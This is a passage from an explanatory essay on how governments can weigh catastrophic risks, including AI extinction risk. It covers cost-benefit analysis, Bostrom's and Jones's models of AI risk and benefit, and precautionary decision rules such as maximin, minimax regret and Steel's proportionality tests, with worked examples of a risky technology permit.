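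The break-even point also moves with the accounting. The table shows the decision for the two extreme estimates and for the two possible averages.

| How the regulator values lives | Break-even chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only, $7 million each | 1 in 1,280 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Americans only, $11.8 million each | 1 in 2,160 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
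| Americans only, $7 million each, deaths ten years away discounted at 7% | 1 in 650 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Everyone in the world, $7 million each | 1 in 35,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

A low VSL and a high discount rate are cautious assumptions when a government is deciding whether to pay for safety measures, because they reduce the estimated benefits. They make a permit easier to approve, however, because they also reduce the estimated cost of the deaths it might cause. Under Shulman and Thornley's conservative assumptions, the regulator would approve the permit even at a risk of 1 in 1,000, provided the danger was ten years away. An agency that wants to err on the side of safety therefore can't use the same conservative values for every decision.

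Whether to count foreigners matters even more than the discount rate. Valuing their lives at $7 million each is more than the usual method would give, since people in poorer countries can pay less for safety, but leaving them out values their lives at zero.

### When the expected loss has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis requires the expected loss to be finite. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that it may be infinite for some catastrophes. Scientists estimate how the climate works from limited data, so they are unsure about their models as well as the outcomes those models predict. This extra uncertainty gives the probability distribution a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Further learning does not fully remove the fat tail.

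Fat tails can make the expected loss from a risk infinite. Suppose, for example, that there is a chance p that income falls to a tenth of its present level, a chance p/10 that it falls to a hundredth, and so on, and that each further tenfold fall does ten times as much harm because people value a dollar far more when they have almost nothing. Each possible fall then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and since there is no end to the possible falls, the total is infinite. Society would have to give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman called his general version of this result the dismal theorem.

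Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but found that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. In the example, if each further fall is twenty times less likely instead of ten, each adds half as much as the one before and the total is finite. The total is also finite if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them. In practice, data on ordinary events can rarely show how fast the probability of extreme ones declines.

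The calculation for the prevention programme avoids the theorem by capping the loss. At $7 million per death, a global catastrophe that kills five-ninths of humanity costs the United States about $1.3 quadrillion, and human extinction costs $2.3 quadrillion. Extinction is then less than twice as bad as the catastrophe, because the calculation assigns no value to later generations. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about extinction will think this cap is much too low.

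### Several catastrophes at once

Measures that each pass a cost-benefit test may not all be worth taking together, as the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Once some threats have been removed, people can expect a richer future, so removing another threat adds less to their welfare.

Suppose a society faces three equal threats and would give up 20% of its income to remove any one of them if it had to live with the other two. Removing each threat costs 15% of its remaining income. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, the society would pay 20% to remove the first threat, 16.7% for the second and 14.3% for the third. It should therefore remove two and live with the third, even though each project passes when considered alone.

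Measures against the same threat can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of infection at that scale, and better detection would halve the chance that it leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever is added second removes only 0.25. Evaluating the prevention programme as a package avoids counting the same benefit twice. A package can still pass a cost-benefit test while containing items that aren't worth their cost, so a finance ministry should also check what each item adds to the rest.

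### Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence

Counting only people alive today can also favour taking an enormous risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He suggests that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

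His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

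(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit falls to 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

A launch can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the chance of disaster starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r, while people go on dying at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, the death rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

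t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. In both cases, the formula implies launching when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or about 19%. After that, another year of waiting costs more expected life through ordinary deaths than it saves through extra safety. If the risk falls by 50% a year instead, it is worth waiting until it reaches about 3%.

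These results depend heavily on how much people value distant years. If the risk is 50% and never falls, launching at once is best without discounting, but never launching is best at a discount rate of 3% a year, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. More elaborate versions of the model often favour a pause of months or a few years between building the system and fully releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest during this pause, because researchers can test the actual system. He also argues that if tests can reveal danger, developers should let the launch date depend on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

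The best launch date differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on these assumptions they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually make the best date earlier.

Bostrom says that his models leave out future generations and do not support any particular policy on their own. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning not to fixate on the numbers. He also says that nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and that attempts to delay it could push the work into secret or military projects, or lead to a permanent ban. But he thinks a short pause by a leading developer could be useful, and would end by itself when competitors caught up.

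The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these caveats are not enough, because policymakers may take the conclusions literally. He objects that the models reduce people's interests almost entirely to their own well-being, although many people also care about what happens to humanity after they die. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. The objection about preferences is a serious problem for using the 97% figure in a cost-benefit analysis, because the VSL comes from the risks people actually accept, whereas Bostrom's simplest model assumes that everyone wants to maximise their expected years of life. Bostrom's later versions include more cautious attitudes to risk, which lengthen the best wait only moderately, but they still leave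 out any wish for humanity to continue.

The models also treat two different disasters as equal. Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction can also be read as the expected share of people killed. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years would be as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Many people would consider the first an atrocity, and those who care about humanity's survival would consider the second even worse.

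Another weak point is the assumption that ordinary medicine will not extend life. If other research could raise life expectancy to 700 years, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait.

### Jones's models of growth and risk

The economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious results when the main benefit of AI is money. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a small risk of extinction. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption. In the model, society should keep using the AI until this ratio reaches g/δ, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. At a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should use the AI for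 a while. At 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the current ratio of six, so society should not use the AI at all.

How long to keep running the AI at a 1% annual risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

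A second model in Jones assumes that the risk occurs only once, when AI is adopted, and calculates the highest risk worth accepting. It also covers the extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite, and the possibility that AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
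| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For the two higher values of γ, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a much larger one. Extra years of life can offset lost years directly, while extra money is worth less the more people have. Longer lives explain most of the gap between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's, since they provide almost all the benefit in Bostrom's simplest model. Giving more weight to the future does not necessarily lower the acceptable risk, because future generations would live longer too. In one version with very little discounting, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%.

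Jones acknowledges that the models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree. He adds that it may be best to delay using AI while safety work lowers the risk. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the options of pausing for safety work and of growing without AI. He found that economic growth from sources other than AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

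In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. The main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years and a value of a statistical life of $10 million. It also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of the extinction risk, and that spending a full year's national income would eliminate half of that avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of national income every year for a decade, even with no weight on future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best budget averages 8.1%.

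An analysis that counts only living people can justify spending more than a hundred times the cost of the prevention programme, which is about 0.14% of American national income a year. Shulman and Thornley recommend cost-benefit analysis partly because it avoids the extreme demands of longtermism, but in Jones's main case the spending it supports is also very large. The result depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured. The best budget is zero in a third of the simulations, and also in the main case if spending is only a fifth as effective as assumed.

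## Precautionary principles

Supporters of a precautionary principle think that when a danger is serious, a government unsure how well safety spending works is often wrong to wait for better evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded its link with lung disease because it was unproven, and by the time scientists had proved the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

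### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

There are many versions of the principle, but writers usually start from two texts. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify delaying cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. The Wingspread Statement, written at a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, covers any activity that threatens human health or the environment. It states that "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. The activity's proponents bear the burden of proof. The decision must be open and democratic, and must consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

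In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel uses "tripod" for the three parts that any version of the precautionary principle has to specify: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution.

| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Harm to health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, with some causes and effects unproven |
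| Response | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures | Take precautions, and make the proponent show that the activity is safe |

The Rio wording is weaker because it removes one excuse for inaction without requiring action. It would stop a finance minister from rejecting the prevention programme merely because its effects are uncertain. The minister could still argue that the programme is not cost-effective, and would need some other method to decide whether that is true. The Wingspread wording would require the government to do something about activities that might cause a catastrophe, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend.

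For the risky permit, Wingspread would require the developer to show that the technology is safe. The regulator has to set the standard of proof, which need not be proof beyond all doubt, since no developer could provide that. The decision depends on the standard chosen. If the developer must show that the chance of a global catastrophe is below 1 in 500, even the most pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, but if the limit is 1 in 100,000, the developer must first show that the pessimistic estimates are wrong.

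### Rules for action, standards of evidence and procedures

Precautionary principles can serve three purposes. Some are rules for choosing what to do. The philosopher David Resnik's version, for example, calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats.

Other versions of the principle set a standard of evidence. The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. A regulator who followed Jonas would treat the risk of the permit as close to 1 in 1,000. Critics object that systematically discounting the evidence on one side leads to distorted beliefs. Defenders reply that a scientist who wants to know the truth has good reason to avoid false alarms, but for a regulator it may be far worse to miss a real danger. Toxicologists already work this way when they take a dose that seems acceptable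 in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. The factor is a safety margin to use until better information arrives, not an estimate of how much more sensitive people are than animals.

A third group of principles governs the procedure for reaching a decision. One puts the burden of proof on developers, which gives them a reason to investigate the dangers of their products, whereas a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" can reward them for not looking. Another rules out every option that has any chance of an outcome below some fixed level, and leaves the choice among the rest to other methods. Taken literally, this would rule out every option in both test cases, because a global catastrophe is possible whatever the government does.

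### Does the principle forbid everything?

The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he considers a strong version that requires regulation, whatever the cost, even when the evidence of a danger to health, safety or the environment is speculative. He argues that this version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power as too dangerous may burn more coal instead, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A strict limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year to save between five and just over a hundred lives, and Sunstein notes that large expenditures also harm health.

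Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do more readily than the harm it might prevent. They also tend to assume that nature is benign. Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle, which say only that action does not require certainty, but he regards them as truisms. They can still be useful, since some people reject them. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nothing costly should be done about global warming until its dangers were certain.

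Defenders reply that few people hold the strong version. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel reviewed supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild measures such as the US warning label on products containing saccharin. Needless delay in regulating, however, had repeatedly led to serious and lasting harm. This record supports a bias towards precaution for pollutants and chemicals. It is weaker evidence for precaution about a technology that might cause or prevent a global catastrophe.

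Steel also has a more general answer. It is not enough to require a minimum standard of evidence before the principle applies, because the side effects of a precaution may meet that standard too. Steel's solution is to require that precautions be proportionate, which involves two tests:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the first test, choose the less costly.

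Suppose a government wants to start a war to remove a possible threat from another country. A version of the precautionary principle that bans anything that might cause mass death would count against the threat, but also against the war. If every version that supports the war also counts against it, the principle cannot justify the war. Steel mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a possible example.

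Another response is to limit the principle to the worst dangers. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which would support elaborate measures against potentially catastrophic risks even when nobody can assign them a probability. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols has developed a version with eight conditions, which specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much decision-makers need to know about it and which precautions are suitable. Narrowing the principle removes the conflict over arsenic, but not the conflict that arises when either choice could lead to catastrophe.

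### Maximin and Gardiner's four conditions

The usual way to turn precaution into an exact rule is maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. It can give poor advice, as in this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects option A because its worst outcome is 6 and option B's is 5, regardless of how much better option B is in scenario 1. If scenario 1 has a probability of 99%, option B has an expected value of 14.9 and option A has 6.99.

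The rule looks better in an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, it seems foolish to risk being shot for the sake of an extra $50. Gardiner drew on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls to identify four conditions under which maximin is reasonable:

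1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

The fourth condition is the trigger that plain maximin lacks. Hopster reports that the philosopher Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement", one of several names for it.

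Gardiner thought that climate change met all four conditions, because the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy. Sunstein disagreed about the second. He argued that a policy aimed only at avoiding the worst climate outcomes would raise energy prices sharply and probably increase unemployment and poverty, losses that no government can treat as minor.

Steel also objects that when all four conditions hold, the decision is easy and many other rules lead to the same choice as maximin, so their agreement is little help in choosing a rule when precaution requires large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the easy cases, arguing that a handful of safety practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does. The philosopher Lara Buchak would drop the first condition. In *Philosophical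 foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she bases precaution on giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

### Sunstein on maximin without probabilities

In a 2024 article, Sunstein asks whether regulators should follow maximin when they know what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. Some economists deny that anyone is ever in this position because, they argue, people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that the dogs still wouldn't know the real odds. He sees no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. He also rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint makes sense only if decision-makers have probabilities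 to ignore.

Sunstein worries mainly about what society gives up by following maximin. Even without probabilities, a regulator can often tell how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology would bring at best $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst a loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, although the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain. For AI, he argues that eliminating the worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

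Maximin's drawback grows with the number of dangers. A society might face 20 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and 20 others that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. It can remove any of them at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will spend first on the potential catastrophes, and after removing a few it may have no money left for the disasters with a 90% chance of happening.

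Sunstein argues against applying maximin automatically, but he does not conclude that the rule is irrational or reject expensive safety measures. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the others', the options offer similar gains, and following the rule does not mean giving up too much. He believes decision theory cannot replace judgement in the hardest cases. He concludes that strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

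### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another rule that does not require probabilities. The regret of an outcome is how much worse it is than the best outcome that any available option would have produced in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used the example of a dying lake to show how a precautionary principle differs from maximin. A government can add iron acetate to the lake or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die either way. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water has a value of −5.

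| | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

(The encyclopedia prints the first −5 as 5, but its own regret figures require −5.)

If opinion 1 is right, doing nothing leaves the lake 7 points worse off than treating it. If either of the others is right, the treatment causes 5 points of needless harm. Minimax regret therefore favours the treatment. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the treatment's worst case is a dead lake with poisoned animals around it. Hansson considered doing nothing the more precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by choosing caution.

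The prevention programme has the same structure as the lake example. The worst outcome with the programme is that a global catastrophe happens anyway, after the country has spent $400 billion. The worst outcome without it is the same catastrophe with the money unspent, so plain maximin rejects the programme. Maximin gives no weight to a lower chance of disaster, which is a serious defect in a rule for catastrophic risks.

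Minimax regret supports the programme. If the country funds it and it makes no difference, the regret is $400 billion. If the country saves the money and the programme would have prevented a global catastrophe, the regret is about $1.3 quadrillion, on the valuation of American lives used earlier. But minimax regret, like maximin, ignores probabilities, so the same reasoning would support spending up to about $640 trillion, more than twenty times annual American national income, on any measure that might possibly work, however small its chance.

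### The risky permit, with and without a safe refusal

Suppose first that refusing the permit is safe, in the sense that the country loses only the $1 trillion. Minimax regret and maximin then both recommend refusal. Gardiner's conditions also seem to hold, with some room for argument:

- Expert estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so there is no reliable probability, although there is an upper limit.
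- A global catastrophe is unacceptable, and at least some experts consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of one realistic.
- Whether people care little about the gain depends on who they are. A rich country can do without $3,000 per person more easily than a poor one, and most of the people at risk live abroad and would gain nothing.

Sunstein suggests a simpler test for when regulators know the range of possible values. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it, whatever the probabilities within that range. The test does not settle the permit decision, because the break-even risk of 1 in 1,280 falls inside the range of expert estimates.

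Another reason for caution is that a government can reverse a refusal but not a global catastrophe. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when decision-makers may learn more later, an option that keeps other choices open has extra value. For example, leaving a rainforest standing has this value because it can still be cleared next year, while a cleared forest is almost impossible to restore. If two more years of research would narrow the estimates for the permit, postponing the decision may be worth the lost income even to someone who is not especially averse to risk.

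Now suppose refusal is also dangerous. The technology might be the best defence against engineered pandemics, and expert estimates of the chance that going without it leads to a global catastrophe range up to 1 in 5,000. Granting and refusing then have the same worst outcome, so maximin no longer gives any reason to refuse. A rule against every option that might cause a global catastrophe forbids both, as Sunstein's objection predicts.

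Steel's method can still give an answer. The regulator first sets a safety target, here avoiding a global catastrophe, and then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle does not forbid both options. A rule against any option with a credible risk estimate of 1 in 2,000 or more forbids the permit, whose highest estimate is 1 in 1,000, but allows refusal. If the highest estimate for refusal were 1 in 500, a slightly higher threshold, above 1 in 1,000, would forbid refusal and allow the permit. The principle then amounts to comparing the most pessimistic credible estimates for each option, so the decision depends heavily on whose estimates count as credible, and a single alarming study can reverse it.

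The efficiency test also matters, because a regulator usually has options between a full permit and a ban. If a limited licence with strict containment met the safety target and kept most of the $1 trillion, Steel's principle would favour it over a ban.

### Peterson's proof of incoherence

Some philosophers think that no refinement can save the principle as a rule for choosing between actions. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, offered two proofs that it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. The more powerful one has four premises, in which a "fatal" outcome is any outcome worse than some cut-off:

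- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the other act is better, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- Archimedes: if a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome would make up for this exactly.
- Dominance: if one act has at least as good an outcome as another whatever happens, the second is not preferable to it.
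- Total order: any two acts can be compared, and the comparisons don't contradict one another.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates the Archimedean premise with two sets of probabilities, shown here as two acts. Only the outcome worth −10 is fatal.

| Value of the outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
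| Second act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

The second act is less likely to produce the best outcome, but its lower chance of the fatal outcome makes up for this. By the Archimedean premise, the two acts are therefore equally good. But the first act is much more likely to be fatal, so by the precaution premise the second act is better. These conclusions contradict each other. Peterson's proof requires only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another, not exact probabilities.

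Peterson's other proof uses a stricter precaution premise, under which two acts are equally good if they are equally likely to have a fatal outcome. Suppose one act has a 1.5% chance of killing a thousand people and a 0.5% chance of killing a million, while another has a 0.5% chance of killing a thousand and a 1.5% chance of killing a million. The premise implies that the acts are equally good, since each has a 2% chance of a fatal outcome, but the first is surely better because it is less likely to kill a million people.

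Boyer-Kassem objects that the main proof assumes decision-makers can list all the possible outcomes, but precaution may matter most when they can't. Nobody expected the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans to damage the ozone layer, for example. Boyer-Kassem also objects to the Archimedean premise, which assumes that ordinary gains can make up for a higher chance of disaster. Believers in precaution deny this, so the proof shows only that their view conflicts with a premise they had no reason to accept.

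The third objection is that Peterson's precaution premise takes account of only the most likely way each act could prove fatal. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose one repair method has a single fatal fault with a probability of 10%, and another has five separate fatal faults with a probability of about 4% each. Under the premise, the second method is preferable because 4% is less than 10%, although that method is about twice as likely to kill the team. Peterson defended the proof, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained in reply that nobody had shown the principle to be incoherent.

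*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) strengthens Peterson's case by proving both results from fewer assumptions. Stewart's versions do not assume dominance or total order, and they allow outcomes with no common measure of value. They require only that a decision-maker can pick out the acceptable options from any set. Stewart replaces the Archimedean premise with the assumption that, in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the act that is sufficiently more likely to be catastrophic is still acceptable. Stewart's new precaution premise also uses the total chance of the catastrophic outcome to compare acts, so it correctly rules out the more dangerous repair method.

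Stewart's result leaves defenders of strict precaution with an uncomfortable choice between insisting that no benefit, however large, ever justifies a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe and allowing an exception, which would mean giving up the strict principle. The objection about unknown outcomes still has some force, since even Stewart's framework requires a provisional list of what might happen. For the permit, much depends on which probabilities count as negligible. A strict principle would demand little if it treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a global catastrophe as negligible, but it would be very demanding if it applied even to a 1 in a million chance.

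Stewart suggests a compromise that weighs trade-offs first and then applies precaution. The decision-maker keeps every option that is best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then chooses the one with the least bad worst-case expected result. With American lives valued at $7 million each, granting the permit is best on the optimistic estimate and refusing it is best on the pessimistic one, so both options are kept. The decision-maker then refuses the permit, because refusal has the better worst-case expected result. Other philosophers reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first.

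### The price of precaution

A precautionary principle also needs a rule for when a government should stop studying or reducing a danger. Steel's efficiency test identifies the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but leaves open how much safety to aim for. With ordinary dangers, officials can settle on a reasonable limit, because at some point reaching a decision matters more than being surer about it. This reasoning seems to fail for human extinction because the outcome is so bad. However much a government has already spent, it always appears to have a strong reason to spend more. The philosopher Christian Munthe calls this the "black hole challenge", since each possible cause of extinction could take all the time and money available for anything else.

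Munthe's response begins with the "price of precaution", his term for everything a society gives up to be safer, including direct costs, new risks that the precautions create, and benefits that arrive late or never. A theory of precaution must justify what is given up as well as the safety. How much it is acceptable to give up depends on the alternatives. If a new drug treats a serious disease that has no other treatment, patients lose a great deal by waiting for more tests. If a decent treatment already exists, they lose less by waiting. By the same logic, a prosperous country can justify giving up more to avoid the risky permit than one that needs the $1 trillion to feed its people.

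Munthe considers two ways to limit precaution. One is to identify an option that is good enough, beyond which further precaution becomes much harder to justify. What counts as good enough has to be a fixed standard, because if it were a compromise between the available options, the threat of extinction would pull it towards spending everything on precaution. A fixed standard might rule out, for instance, abandoning clean water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to pay for escape to other planets. Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough.

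The other way relies on human psychology. People are reluctant to begin a huge project with no clear plan, and once they have begun they find new reasons to continue. A government should therefore decide in advance when a programme will end and what would make it stop early. The prevention programme, with its fixed budget and ten-year term, already has an end point. The government could add a review after five years and agree beforehand to cut any measure that had failed its tests by then. Munthe accepts that such limits will be somewhat arbitrary, but he finds this approach slightly more promising than searching for a good enough option because the limits only have to work reasonably well.

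## Choosing when probabilities are unknown

Precautionary rules focus on the worst that could happen, but engineers and planners often look for an option that does acceptably well on many models of the future, instead of the one that does best on a single model. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, illustrates the danger of relying on a single model with a plan to save the Sumatran rhino. In 1987, scientists compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. Based on experts' judgements of how likely various threats were, they calculated that captive breeding had the highest expected value. Policymakers adopted it, with disastrous results. A captive population is especially vulnerable to demographic accidents, and the ranking depended heavily on how likely the scientists thought such accidents were.

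A reasonable decision can still have a bad outcome, but Sprenger thinks precaution should guard against relying on a probability that nobody knows well. On his view, a government has taken enough care over an environmental hazard when models built on different assumptions agree that the hazard is negligible. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a mistake.

### Are some risks impossible to quantify?

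Regulators need a special method only if probabilities can be missing. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reviews the dispute over "deep uncertainty", where nobody can give numerical probabilities. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some events, such as a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The economists John Kay and Mervyn King say the same of pandemics, nuclear annihilation and domination by robots, and they think people can discuss these only by telling stories.

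Milton Friedman argued that people's choices imply probabilities, a view Sunstein rejects. For example, someone who says that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still takes the train to work, and would stay home if the chance seemed more than negligible.

The Dutch book argument goes further and treats a probability as a betting price. Suppose someone will pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if a technology proves dangerous, and $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it proves safe. The two tickets cost $110 and exactly one pays out, so the buyer is certain to lose $10. Someone whose two prices add up to less than $100 is certain to lose money by selling both tickets at those prices. Only prices that obey the laws of probability avoid such losses. The argument's conclusion is therefore that a rational person must have numerical probabilities.

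This assumes that a rational person will take one side of any bet, but many people would decline both. Someone might pay at most $10 for the first ticket but sell it only for $60 or more. They have no single probability of danger, yet nobody can guarantee them a loss if their prices for the second ticket are consistent with those for the first.

Phillips-Robins answers that a regulator can't decline to choose, because doing nothing about climate change is also a policy, and society will be worse off if it turns out to be the wrong one. But having to choose doesn't give the regulator a probability. If a regulator counts American lives at $7 million each, refusing the risky permit makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe above 1 in 1,280. We can't tell from a refusal which probability above that threshold the regulator has in mind, or whether they have one in mind at all.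 Similarly, the philosopher Jon Elster argues that a political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubts that anyone would act on it.

Phillips-Robins also argues, on practical grounds, that intuition and rules of thumb are open to the same biases as probability estimates, and that a regulator who wants to ignore far-fetched dangers needs at least a rough number to identify them. These are good reasons to estimate probabilities where possible, but the estimate could be a range.

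### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs as the set of all probability estimates that the evidence does not rule out. Stewart uses such sets to represent partial rankings of likelihood, in which one event is at least as probable as another only if every estimate in the set agrees. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee in which each member holds one of the estimates. One option is better than another if every member gives it a higher expected value. If the members disagree, the two options are unranked.

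The table applies this to the permit, with American lives valued at $7 million each and refusal assumed to be safe. It also includes a hypothetical limited licence, which keeps $900 billion of the benefit and a tenth of the risk.

| Expected net benefit | If the permit's risk is 1 in a million | If the permit's risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full permit | $999 billion | −$283 billion |
| Limited licence | $900 billion | $772 billion |
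| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

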